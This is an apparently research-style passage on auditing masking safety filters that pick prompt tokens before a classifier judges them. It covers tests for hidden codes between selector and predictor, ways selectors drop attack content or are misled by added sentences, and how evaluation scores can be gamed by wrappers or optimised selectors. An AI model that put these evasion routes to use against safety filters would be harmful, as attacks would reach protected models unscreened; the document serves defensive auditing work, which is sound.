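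Combinations also cause a problem because the loss scores each token separately. Suppose a prompt names two chemicals that are dangerous only together, and a content-removing filter needs to delete one of them. If labellers mark the first chemical in half of such prompts and the second in the other half, the selector's best estimate is a 50 per cent chance of deletion for each. The filter then removes both chemicals if its cutoff is just below 50 per cent and leaves both in the prompt if it is just above. Labellers could agree to mark both every time, but they would first have to recognise the combination as dangerous.

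## Testing whether the mask carries the verdict

An operator can check a finished filter for a private code between selector and predictor, regardless of how the selector was trained. The least demanding test is to predict the verdict from the positions of the masked words alone. A more demanding test is to pass the kept words to a new predictor that was not trained with the selector. The most demanding is to estimate how much information about the verdict the choice of mask adds to the kept words. Researchers developed these tests on images, synthetic data and other kinds of text, so none of the results below comes from a masking safety filter. The tests suit masks that keep evidence, because a mask that removes content ought to differ between attacks and harmless texts.

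An auditor also has to choose which labels to use in the tests. Puli and colleagues distinguish between explaining the data and explaining a model. The tests show whether the kept tokens are evidence of harm if the labels are the true safety labels, and whether those tokens account for what the filter did if the labels are the filter's own verdicts. For IBProtector, the verdict would be whether the protected model refused.

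### Predicting the label from the mask alone

The auditor runs the selector on a few thousand prompts, discards the words and keeps each row of ones and zeros. A small classifier trains on most of the rows and predicts the label for the rest. Its accuracy $A$ sets a minimum on the information in the mask. For two equally common labels, the minimum in bits is

$$1+A\log_2A+(1-A)\log_2(1-A)$$

An accuracy of 80 per cent means that the mask carries at least 0.28 bits about the label, and 95 per cent means at least 0.71. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* uses the same link between accuracy and information, because calculating the information directly takes too much computation for large inputs.

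The test in that paper used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the masks classified almost 80 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images. Collusion cannot explain this result, because the masks came from methods that score how much each pixel matters to an already trained classifier, and no predictor was trained alongside them. The masks may instead reveal the class through the object's shape, for example by following the outline of a horse.

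The position of attacks within prompts can produce the same false alarm. Li and colleagues point out that attacks in the data used to train prompt-injection defences often sit in the later part of the prompt. A faithful selector would then keep tokens near the end of prompts that contain attacks and elsewhere in harmless ones, so a mask-only classifier would do well. Models can learn this pattern without a selector, as the defended version of Llama 3 did when it refused most harmless questions that came second in a prompt.

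Success in this test therefore suggests a code but doesn't prove there is one. To follow up, an auditor could place the same harmful passages at the start, middle and end of longer texts, do the same with harmless passages of equal length, and repeat the test. If the mask was only following the passage, the classifier should lose most of its advantage. If the mask still predicts the label, a code becomes more likely.

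An auditor could also test whether the filter's predictor can detect the mask. The CIFAR-10 experiments included a network trained to identify which pixels a filler had replaced. It made almost no errors when the filler was a fixed colour, but many more when each replacement was a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels. The auditor could train a similar network for a filter that deletes tokens or replaces them with natural text. If that network cannot locate the changes, the filter's predictor will probably have difficulty decoding a verdict from the masked positions.

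A filter can be encoding even when the mask-only classifier does poorly. In the earlier example of three fair coin flips, the third flip decides which of the other two matters, and the label matches the relevant flip 90 per cent of the time. The selector shows only the relevant flip. Its mask reveals how the third flip landed, but the third flip alone is independent of the label, so a mask-only classifier is right half the time. The selector is still encoding, because the mask becomes informative about the label once the kept value is known. The test can also miss a selector that keeps a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, since the two marks may occur in the same positions.

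### Scoring the kept tokens with a separate evaluator

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced alongside REAL-X, replaces the filter's predictor with an evaluator trained on random masks. The auditor trains the evaluator on labelled prompts, keeping each token with probability one half, as REAL-X does for its predictor. The selector is not involved in this training. The auditor then runs the selector on new prompts, gives the evaluator only the kept tokens, and compares the evaluator's performance with that of the filter's predictor on the same selections.

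A private code helps the filter's predictor but not the evaluator, so it creates a performance gap between them. Jethani and colleagues used this gap to detect L2X's one-pixel code.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, count a drop of 10 per cent as a sign of encoding. But a filter that does not encode the verdict can also lose accuracy, because its predictor specialises in one selector's masks while the evaluator must handle every possible mask. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 7 points even for REAL-X, whose predictor had trained on random masks.

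Checking the evaluator makes the gap easier to interpret. Jethani and colleagues found that their evaluator gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, though this comparison is feasible only for small inputs. In *Don't be fooled* (2023), Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath checked that their evaluators matched the original models on complete inputs. They also required only that every possible mask have some chance of appearing in training. An auditor whose filter keeps 20 tokens out of 200 could therefore train the evaluator on many masks that keep about 20 tokens.

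*Don't be fooled* provides another check by proving that a selector without access to the true label cannot, on average, choose tokens that predict the label better than the full text does. If the evaluator scores the selections above the full prompts, either the evaluator is wrong or the selector had access to the label. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55 per cent chance of readmission. Dropping the word "denies" from "pt denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80 per cent.

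In tests on heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, many methods that received the true label exceeded the full-input score. Two methods that did not receive it also exceeded the score slightly, one on the photographs and the other on the summaries. With a perfect evaluator, those two could not have exceeded it, so their excess roughly measures the evaluator's error. An auditor can get the same measure by scoring the full prompts as well as the selections.

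Accuracy can hide the gap altogether. When the coin-flip selector shows a 1, the evaluator predicts a label of 1 with 70 per cent confidence, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. A predictor that knows the code makes the same prediction with 90 per cent confidence and is right equally often. The gap in accuracy is zero. The two models differ only in confidence, which the log-likelihood version of EVAL-X takes into account:

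$$\text{EVAL-X}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y\mid x_v)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the set of positions the selector chose, $x_v$ is the tokens in those positions, and $q(y\mid x_v)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to the label $y$. The evaluator scores 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or −0.44, and the predictor scores 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.33. If both models were perfect, the gap between their scores would be zero only for a selector that does not encode.

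Puli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. Several encoding selections tied with the best possible selection when EVAL-X was measured by accuracy or by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks one class above the other. An auditor should therefore compare log-likelihoods, although accuracy is enough to catch a code as crude as L2X's.

### What the choice of mask adds

A gap between two trained models can come from either of them. Puli and colleagues measure encoding more directly with a quantity they call ENCODE-METER:

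$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

$E_v$ equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly the positions $v$ and 0 otherwise, $a$ stands for the tokens at those positions, and $I$ is mutual information. For texts with tokens $a$ at positions $v$, the formula measures how much information the selector's choice of those positions gives about the label, beyond what the tokens themselves provide. This quantity is zero if and only if the selector does not encode.

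For the coin flips, suppose the selector shows that the first flip is a 1. As before, the chance that the label is 1 is 70 per cent given that value alone, 90 per cent if the selector chose to show that flip, and 50 per cent if it chose the other one. Without knowledge of the choice, the uncertainty about the label is

$$-0.7\ln0.7-0.3\ln0.3=0.611\ \text{nats}$$

Once we know which mask the selector chose, the remaining uncertainty is 0.325 nats in one case and 0.693 in the other, for an average of 0.509. The choice of mask therefore adds 0.611 − 0.509, or about 0.10 nats of information. By symmetry, the result is the same for every value the selector can show.

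Puli and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, STRIPE-X, by subtracting a multiple of ENCODE-METER from EVAL-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi$$

They set the weight $\alpha$ to 20, so the coin-flip selector scores −0.44 − 20 × 0.102, or about −2.5. For comparison, if the label is 1 half the time and the kept tokens carry no information about it, the evaluator can only answer 50 per cent and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A selection that does not encode never scores below this no-information line if the estimates are accurate, whereas one that encodes always does if the weight is large enough.

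The same calculation gives the scores of some other selectors for these flips:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third flip and the relevant flip | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant flip only | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the first flip | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always the third flip | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The faithful selection ranks first on both scores. Its mask changes from case to case, but it does not encode, because the third flip is visible and explains the change. EVAL-X ranks the encoding selection second, ahead of two selectors that show less useful evidence but hide nothing about how it was chosen, while STRIPE-X ranks the encoding selection last.

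Any weight above about 2.5 would have put this selector's score below the threshold. Detecting a weaker code requires a larger weight, which also magnifies errors. At a weight of 20, an error of 0.02 nats in ENCODE-METER shifts the score by 0.4. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated known encoding selections from known non-encoding ones. An auditor could calibrate the weight similarly by building a first-word code and a non-encoding keyword rule for the same prompts, then checking that the score separates them.

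The no-information line also depends on how common each label is. If 5 per cent of prompts are unsafe, always predicting a 5 per cent risk scores −0.20, so the line is at −0.20 instead of −0.69. An auditor who used −0.69 in that case could pass a filter that encodes the verdict in its mask.

To estimate ENCODE-METER from data, Puli and colleagues train another network to predict whether the selector chose a given set of positions. The network receives the tokens in those positions, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it. If the label improves the prediction, the label and the selector's choice are linked in a way that the tokens do not explain. In the coin-flip case, when the first flip is a 1, the chance that the selector chose that flip is 50 per cent if the label is unknown, 64 per cent if the label is 1, and 17 per cent if the label is 0.

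### Why ROAR and FRESH miss the code

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is an older test of whether an explanation selects the important inputs. It blanks out the selected inputs, trains a new classifier on the rest, and gives the explanation a high score if that classifier does badly. Puli and colleagues treat another method, FRESH, as the same test except that it deletes the selected inputs instead of blanking them out.

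Both give the coin-flip selector a perfect score because the leftover flips contain no information about the label, which is also why the selector passes complement control. A selector that shows all three flips gets the same score, so ROAR cannot distinguish the complete explanation from one that omits the deciding flip.

ROAR can also err in the other direction by underrating a sound mask. Its classifier trains on the selector's own masks, so it can learn any code they contain, as Jethani and colleagues point out. In the earlier left-or-right example, the blank area still shows where the object was, so ROAR wrongly indicates that important information remained.

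*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measured how much such leaks distort the results. It used retrained classifiers to rank eight explanation methods, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings should broadly agree, but their correlation was −0.01 when a fixed filler replaced the removed pixels. It rose to 0.61 with a filler that made the gaps hard to see.

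EVAL-X avoids both problems but has a narrower guarantee. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode, because the kept tokens must then predict the label as well as the full input does. They call this weak detection. Strong detection requires every selection that doesn't encode to score above every selection that does. The coin-flip table shows that EVAL-X does not meet this requirement.

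The difference matters for compact filters. A filter that keeps a tenth of each prompt usually cannot reach the best possible score, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The highest-scoring selection within its length limit may be one that encodes the verdict. For example, if the coin-flip selector can show only one flip, it scores highest by showing the relevant one.

### Image tests and encoding by REAL-X

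Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images with four patches, two blocks of colour on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determined whether the upper or the lower photograph set the label, much as the third coin flip determined which of the others mattered. In the table, a higher score is better, and a ROAR score of 0.69 means the leftover patches were useless for predicting the label.

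| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant photograph | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, as a signal for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The single patch that best supports the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant photograph only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

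ROAR gave two of the three encoding selections the top score. EVAL-X detected the crude position code but ranked the other two encoding selections above the honest selector that always shows the lower photograph. Only STRIPE-X scored all three encoding selections below −0.69.

The last row was a narrow success. The scores imply an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023 nats for the relevant photograph alone. If both colours were equally common and the networks had recognised every animal, the true figure would have been about 0.22. The estimate therefore seems to have been too low to reflect most of the encoding, and the large weight compensated for this. At a weight of 10, the selection would have scored −0.64 and passed.

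Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on the same images and allowed it one patch. It showed the relevant photograph and hid the colour every time. In simulations much like the coin flips, it did the equivalent on at least 80 per cent of inputs. STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X in both settings.

This seems to conflict with the earlier synthetic tests, in which REAL-X always kept the deciding feature. The results differ because the selector can keep only one patch here. REAL-X's predictor cannot learn a code, but its selector still sees the whole input before choosing, and the relevant photograph helps the predictor more than the colour does.

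A penalty on length can have the same effect as a limit. In the coin-flip example, showing the relevant flip instead of nothing raises the predictor's score by 0.25 nats, and adding the third, deciding flip raises it by another 0.12. If the penalty for each kept flip is between 0.12 and 0.25 nats, REAL-X does best by showing the relevant flip and hiding the deciding one. A developer who trains a safety filter with REAL-X should therefore avoid too strict a limit or too large a penalty, and should still audit the result.

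### Encoding in Llama 3's explanations

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to the film-review experiment, in which Llama 3 often selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. They estimated both parts of the score with fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. EVAL-X was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, giving a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

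The EVAL-X score alone would not have indicated a problem, since it is well above −0.69. The adjectives carry some information about the verdict on the film. The total is low because of the additional information in Llama 3's choice of adjective, an amount close to the 0.10 nats in the coin-flip example. The conclusion doesn't depend on the weight of 20, because any weight above about 1.7 would have taken the total below −0.69.

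Generating the explanations and estimating the score took under two hours on a single graphics processor, but the reviews were unusually easy to audit. All 10,000 followed one of two templates, so the same positions came up repeatedly. The analysis covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the reviews.

### Long prompts and unreliable evaluators

Ordinary prompts rarely produce the same mask twice, because a selector that keeps 10 tokens out of 200 has so many masks to choose from. Even an audit of a million prompts might contain no repeats. A network cannot learn from a single example when the selector chooses a particular mask.

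Puli and colleagues also describe estimating ENCODE-METER with a generative model. If the filter kept "kill someone" from a prompt, a language model would write many new prompts around those words, some for each label. The auditor would run the selector on each new prompt and count how often it chose the same positions. This avoids training a new network for every selector, but the selector would still rarely produce exactly the same mask for a 200-token prompt.

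For long prompts, the gap in log-likelihood between the filter's predictor and the random-mask evaluator may be the most practical substitute, because it doesn't require counting masks. An auditor could estimate how much of the gap comes from evaluator error by giving each prompt the mask of another prompt of the same length, so that the mask can't encode anything about the prompt it covers. If a predictor trained on these shuffled masks also beats the evaluator, the difference shows how much worse the evaluator does because it has to handle every kind of mask. This control follows from the definitions, but none of the experiments described here included it.

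Evaluator error is hard to rule out. *Don't be fooled*, by Jethani and colleagues, notes that an evaluator has to learn a separate prediction for every subset of the input, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the input's length. The evaluator may be more accurate on some subset sizes than on others. In the same paper, REAL-X failed to train on the discharge summaries at any of five settings of its length penalty. The paper says more tuning would probably have fixed this, but safety prompts can be as long and varied as medical notes, so a developer might have the same difficulty.

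Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case of a faulty evaluator. The input contains two meaningless numbers. The evaluator has wrongly learned to predict "yes" with certainty when it sees only the first and "no" with certainty when it sees only the second. A selector that shows the first number whenever the answer is yes, and the second whenever it is no, gets a perfect EVAL-X score from noise. A real evaluator would rarely be this wrong, but a selector that keeps two or three tokens of a long prompt gives it inputs it has seldom seen.

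### Scores that become training targets

These errors become more serious when someone optimises a filter to score well. Hsia and colleagues showed this with comprehensiveness, the drop in a classifier's confidence when the selected words are removed. They put a wrapper around a film-review classifier. The wrapper detected whether the input was a whole review, only the selected words, or only the words left after removing them. The classifier worked as usual on whole reviews, but when the input was only the leftover words, the wrapper set the confidence in the original verdict to zero.

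The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the predictions on whole reviews. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real explanation method scored without it.

Hsia and colleagues then tried to game EVAL-X. Their selector took the classifier's verdict on the whole review and kept the words most typical of that verdict in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5 per cent with one word, 83.7 per cent with 10 and 92.4 per cent with 100, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier itself. By the rule of a 10 per cent drop in accuracy, the selector passed the EVAL-X test when it kept 10 or more words.

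The evaluator's high score was partly justified, because words typical of bad reviews are real evidence of a bad review. But the selector selected those words to fit a verdict it had already reached, and it would leave out any praise. A safety filter would do the same if it classified a prompt as unsafe and then displayed the prompt's most alarming words, whether or not those words caused the verdict.

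A selector with access to the evaluator can do even better. It can test tokens from a review until one makes the evaluator give the desired answer, so it needs only a single token to match the classifier's accuracy. Hsia and colleagues also tested a selector without access, which chose tokens by a vote among four copies of the evaluator trained on the same data. The real evaluator was then right 80.0 per cent of the time with 10 tokens and 91.0 per cent with 100. Keeping the evaluator's weights secret therefore gives only limited protection if the filter's developer has the same training data.

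Puli and colleagues suggest training selectors to maximise STRIPE-X, which should discourage encoding if the estimates are accurate. This training would also reward a selector for exploiting any errors in the networks that produce the estimates.

A developer who does train on one of these scores needs a separate evaluator for the audit, preferably with a different architecture and different training prompts. The selector should not be able to query this evaluator, and the developer should not use its results to choose between versions of the filter. Picking the best of fifty versions by audit score is also optimisation, and it can favour a version whose code happens to benefit from the evaluator's mistakes.

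## Testing whether attack content is left out of the selection

A filter can pass every test for a private code and still leave the attack out of the text it keeps. A selector that always keeps only the first word, for example, would usually do this. The harm from this omission depends on which model reads the masked text.

### Who reads the masked text

Suppose a long prompt about gardening contains one sentence that asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the selector drops that sentence. If only the classifier reads the masked text, it receives a harmless prompt about gardening and returns "safe". The protected model then receives the original prompt, including the question about the dog, which the classifier never saw.

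If the protected model also reads the masked text, dropping the whole attack removes the danger, because the model cannot answer a question it never receives. But dropping only part of the attack can be worse than dropping nothing. In the earlier example about household chemicals, the selector might keep the question about which ones are dangerous to mix and drop "so I can hurt my flatmate". The model would then have no reason to refuse the question.

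An operator can also have the classifier read the original prompt and send a shortened version only to the protected model. The Token Company sells a general-purpose product that deletes "low-signal" tokens from prompts before a language model reads them. If the classifier runs before such a product, deletion cannot hide an attack from the classifier, but it could still change the prompt after the classifier has approved it, for example by removing the word "not".

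| Who reads the masked text | If the selector drops the whole attack | If it drops only the incriminating words |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | The model receives an attack that nothing has screened | The model receives the full attack after a poorly informed verdict |
| Classifier and protected model | The model never receives the request | The model may answer a request it would have refused |
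| Protected model only | The classifier has seen the attack, and the model never receives it | The classifier may block the prompt; if not, the model may answer |

The gap in the first row can also occur in a filter without a learned mask. Meta's injection detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning every segment. An operator who scanned only the first segment would leave the rest of the prompt unchecked.

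### A commercial filter that deletes tokens before classification

Bear-2-Safety, released in June 2026, is a masking filter whose output goes only to a classifier. The Token Company's *Introducing Bear-2-Safety* describes a small network that gives each token a probability of being kept. The filter deletes tokens whose probability is below a threshold chosen by the operator and sends the rest, in their original order, to a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 4. It is meant to save money, since operators pay for classifiers by the token. The company tells customers to discard the shortened text after classification and never to use it in audit logs or human review.

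According to The Token Company, the strongest setting keeps 95 to 100 per cent of unsafe content and 50 to 70 per cent of safe prompts. To do this, the selector must already have some estimate of whether a text is harmful. If it misclassified an attack as harmless, it would probably delete much more of the text, and the classifier would have less evidence to correct the mistake. This is an inference from the described behaviour, not a reported failure.

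A filter can delete an attack even if it keeps most tokens on average. Keeping 95 per cent of a 200-token prompt means deleting ten tokens, which is enough to remove a short request. The Token Company's *Bear-2-Safety System Card* warns that the filter can delete content the classifier needed. It lists the safety policies that the filter covers and says that content harmful only under some other policy may be deleted. A bank or a hospital with its own rules would therefore need to test the filter on its own examples.

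A private code is a smaller concern here because the company describes its product as an addition to existing classifiers, which were not trained with the selector and so could not have learned a code from it. A classifier given only the mask would probably still predict the label well, because the filter is meant to keep more of an unsafe text than of a safe one.

### Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments

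Early direct evidence about omissions comes from content moderation. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) trained a selector to find every personal attack in Wikipedia comments, because a user who saw only one of several insults highlighted might conclude that the others were acceptable.

They started from Lei and colleagues' design and trained it on about 100,000 comments with crowdsourced labels. They then added an adversary that tried to detect attacks in the left-out text, a version of complement control. The selector paid a penalty of

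$$\lambda\big[f_c(R^c)-f_c(\varnothing)\big]^2$$

where $f_c(R^c)$ is the adversary's score for the left-out text and $f_c(\varnothing)$ is its score for a fully masked comment. The penalty is zero when the left-out text moves the adversary's score no more than a blank comment would.

A comment with many gaps had probably contained an attack, so the adversary could have predicted the label from the gaps alone. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues gave about half the comments in each training batch the mask of another comment, pairing comments that had high attack scores with comments that had low ones.

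They also lowered the predictor's starting estimate of the chance of an attack when the selection is empty, from about 50 per cent to 5 per cent, so that an empty selection meant "no attack". This suits a task in which most harmless comments contain nothing worth highlighting, but it also means that a comment looks harmless by default if the selector drops its only attack.

To evaluate the selections, 40 students highlighted the attacks in 1,089 comments, with about four students per comment. The table compares the models with the students' majority view. The keyword model is a simple classifier that highlights the most suspicious words.

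| Selector | Precision, by token | Recall, by token | Attacks at least partly kept | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword model | 0.62 | 0.12 | 70% | 94% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.38 | 0.52 | 83% | 95% |
| With the 5 per cent default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 86% | 95% |
| With the default and the adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 87% | 95% |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 69% | – |

The adversary raised token recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision. But the share of attacks that the selector at least partly kept rose by only one percentage point, so the adversary mostly helped the selector keep more of the attacks it had already partly kept. Even the best version kept nothing from 13 per cent of the attacks. Verdict accuracy was the same for all three versions despite these differences.

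Carton and colleagues were surprised that the selector found so much of the attack content without the adversary, since the length penalty should have made it stop once it had enough evidence for a verdict. They removed the kept phrases one at a time. Without the adversary, 65 per cent of removals improved the selector's objective, so those phrases were unnecessary. The other removals damaged the prediction so much that removing a phrase worsened the objective on average. The selector seemed to keep extra phrases to avoid dropping ones the predictor needed, because it could not distinguish the two. A more capable selector might drop more of the redundant attacks, which would make an adversary more useful. Carton and colleagues expected a larger benefit in such cases but did not test this.

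The students often disagreed about exactly which words belonged to an attack, so the token scores are less certain than the share of attacks found. The experiment also used small recurrent networks on openly abusive comments, so it offers little guidance on how often a modern selector would miss a disguised request.

### Text added to mislead the model

An attacker can also add text to influence what the selector keeps. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022; not the team that retested IBProtector) tested whether models that select text before predicting can ignore such additions. They added one sentence to the start or end of each test input. Random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence usually lowered a model's score by only one or two points. A sentence written to resemble the input lowered it much more, even though the correct answer stayed the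 same. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review.

The table shows how many points each model lost to these tailored sentences. VIB, the selecting model, keeps a fixed share of the text. A second version was also trained on evidence that people had marked.

| Task | Model that reads everything | VIB | VIB with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 12.8 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
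| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 7.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 28.1 | 20.6 | 30.0 |
| Beer reviews | 34.3 | 5.8 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 20.2 | 34.8 | – |

Selection reduced the damage on four of the five tasks, most on beer reviews. On SQuAD, however, VIB started from a lower score, so the model that read everything still scored slightly higher under attack, with 59.1 against VIB's 56.5.

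The hotel reviews were about cleanliness, and the result depended on the adjective in the added sentence. When that sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to select cleanliness words regardless of what they described. A safety selector that worked the same way would select "kill" in a question about a computer process.

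The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. A test that always put the sentence at the end would have missed most of the drop.

Human marks made little difference to the scores under attack. The two versions of VIB scored 82.6 and 81.4 on FEVER, 63.6 and 63.7 on MultiRC, and 56.5 each on SQuAD. On MultiRC, the marks raised the selector's agreement with human evidence from 15.8 to 36.1, but also raised the share of cases in which it kept the misleading sentence from 35.8 to 58.7 per cent.

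The FEVER results also show that a model can often be right without the marked evidence. With the misleading sentence at the start, VIB dropped the marked evidence in 34 per cent of cases. It still gave the right answer in about three quarters of those cases, on a task where guessing succeeds about half the time. It may have found other evidence in the passage, taken a hint from the wording of the claim, or used a private code. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

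Chen and colleagues improved VIB by adding random Wikipedia sentences during training and teaching the selector to reject them. This cut the loss on FEVER from 5.2 points to 0.6. Using the same method in a safety filter could be dangerous, because hidden instructions are often off-topic too and the selector might learn to skip them.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks can shift a selection towards meaningless tokens without changing the prediction.

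### Training a new predictor on the complement

An auditor can test a finished filter for omissions by freezing the selector, running it on several thousand labelled prompts, and training a new predictor on only the words the selector left out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* ran this test on selectors trained without complement control. The new predictor doesn't affect the selector, so the test works on any filter whose masks the auditor can see.

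An auditor should compare the resulting accuracy with that of the same kind of predictor trained on full prompts and on the text that a random mask of the same length leaves out. If the selector is finding the evidence, the text it leaves out should be less informative than the text the random mask leaves out. The label-aware selector failed this comparison on the beer reviews.

The gaps can mislead this test, as they can mislead ROAR. Deleting the selected tokens without a filler hides most of the gaps. Swapping masks between prompts, as Carton and colleagues did, also helps, but the auditor should use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a batch of 100 has only five harmful prompts, and each prompt has a 50 per cent chance of swapping masks with the prompt at the opposite position in a ranking by harm. On average, half the masks made for harmful prompts stay on harmful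 prompts, so a prompt with such a mask has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, ten times the overall rate. In a balanced batch, the overall rate is also 50 per cent, so the mask doesn't indicate whether the prompt is harmful.

A high score on the complement doesn't prove that the selector dropped the attack. A prompt about building a weapon may name the weapon ten times, and the selector might keep the request but leave several mentions in the complement. The auditor should read the prompts on which the new predictor is most confident and check which words led to its prediction. For a filter that removes content, the auditor would run the test on the text that the filter lets through.

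A low score does not rule out omitted attacks either. If the selector always drops one rare type of attack, the new predictor may see too few examples to learn it. To test for rare attacks, the auditor needs attack passages whose locations are already known.

### Planting harmful passages

The auditor can insert harmful passages into harmless texts, run the selector, and measure how much of each passage survives. Chen and colleagues used a suitable measure, which they called the attack capture rate:

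$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_i\cap K_i|}{|A_i|}$$

$A_i$ is the set of tokens in the planted passage, $K_i$ is the set the selector kept, and $N$ is the number of tests. Their ideal score was zero because the added sentences were distractions, but a safety filter that keeps evidence should score close to one.

An average of 0.5 could mean that the selector kept half of every passage or all of half the passages, so the auditor should also count the passages that the selector dropped entirely. A filter that can keep at most 20 tokens cannot keep all of a 60-token passage, so the auditor should mark in advance the few words that make each passage harmful. For the question about the neighbour's dog, those might be "poison" and "dog".

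The passages need to vary in more than topic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed hateful, offensive and toxic sentences with harmless ones and asked three small language models to list the harmful ones. They varied the input length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, the share and position of harmful sentences, and whether the harm was explicit or implied. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

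Recall fell as the inputs grew longer. The models generally found harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning, and explicit harm more reliably than implied harm. These models read whole texts and had no selector, so the results don't predict a particular filter's blind spots. But they suggest that testing with short prompts that open with an obvious threat would overstate how well a filter works.

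Ghorbanpour and Fraser drew the sentences at random, which let them control each factor but produced texts whose sentences were unrelated. A selector might pick out a planted passage in such a text only because it doesn't fit. An auditor can check for this by planting harmless passages that are equally out of place. If the selector keeps those as often, it may be detecting that a passage was inserted, not that it is harmful. Some tests should also use passages written to fit their surroundings.

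### Right verdicts on attacks the selector dropped

A hypothetical audit uses 1,000 prompts, each containing one harmful passage planted in otherwise harmless text. The filter should classify all of them as unsafe.

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector kept the passage | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| Selector dropped the passage | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

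The selector left the harmful passage out of its selection in 80 of the attacks (8 per cent). In 70 of those cases, the predictor still returned "unsafe", although it had received none of the passage. An evaluation that counted only verdicts would include these 70 among the 98 per cent of attacks that the filter caught.

These 70 verdicts need investigation because something other than the visible evidence must have produced them. The selector may have detected the passage and signalled it through its choice of other words. The predictor may have relied on a shortcut, such as the style of the documents in which the auditor planted the passages. Or the predictor may simply block too many prompts. If the filter wrongly blocks 20 per cent of similar harmless texts, about 16 of the 80 would have received an "unsafe" verdict anyway.

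The auditor can distinguish a signal from the selector to the predictor from other explanations by replacing each harmful passage with a harmless one of the same length and running the filter again. This comparison uses only the prompts where the selector drops both passages. The predictor then receives neither passage, and the surrounding text is identical in both runs. If the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe", the selector must have kept different surrounding words. Since those words are harmless, the selector has conveyed the danger through the mask. If the verdict stays "unsafe", a shortcut or over-blocking is more likely.

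Suppose 50 of the 70 verdicts change. If the operator installed a new classifier that could not read the signal but otherwise performed as well as the old one, at least 50 more attacks would pass. If the new classifier also lacked the old one's shortcuts, all 80 attacks with dropped passages could pass, raising total misses from 20 to 90.

The 70 cases also create a risk on appeal, because a reviewer may overturn the block when the kept words look harmless and release the original prompt, including the attack, to the protected model.

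### Comparing masks from new training runs

A private code can arise by chance from the starting weights, so a training run with a different random seed may produce a different code. An auditor with access to the training system can train the filter several times with new seeds and compare the masks on the same prompts.

Jaccard overlap, a common measure of agreement between two masks, is the number of tokens that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. It is 1 for identical masks and about 0.05 for two random masks that each keep 20 tokens out of 200, since those share two tokens on average.

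Low overlap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove there is a code, because equally accurate models often rely on different inputs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of retrained models. The average overlap between their five most important features was 0.80 for one type of tree-based model, but only 0.38 for a neural network. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes networks that differed only in their seeds and performed alike, but gave the same features very different importance.

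Explanations can be more stable for text models. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) found that explanations varied little across 100 text models that all reached perfect test accuracy on a simple task, and somewhat more when the words in each sentence were in random order. None of these experiments involved training a selector, so they don't provide a threshold for an acceptable mask.

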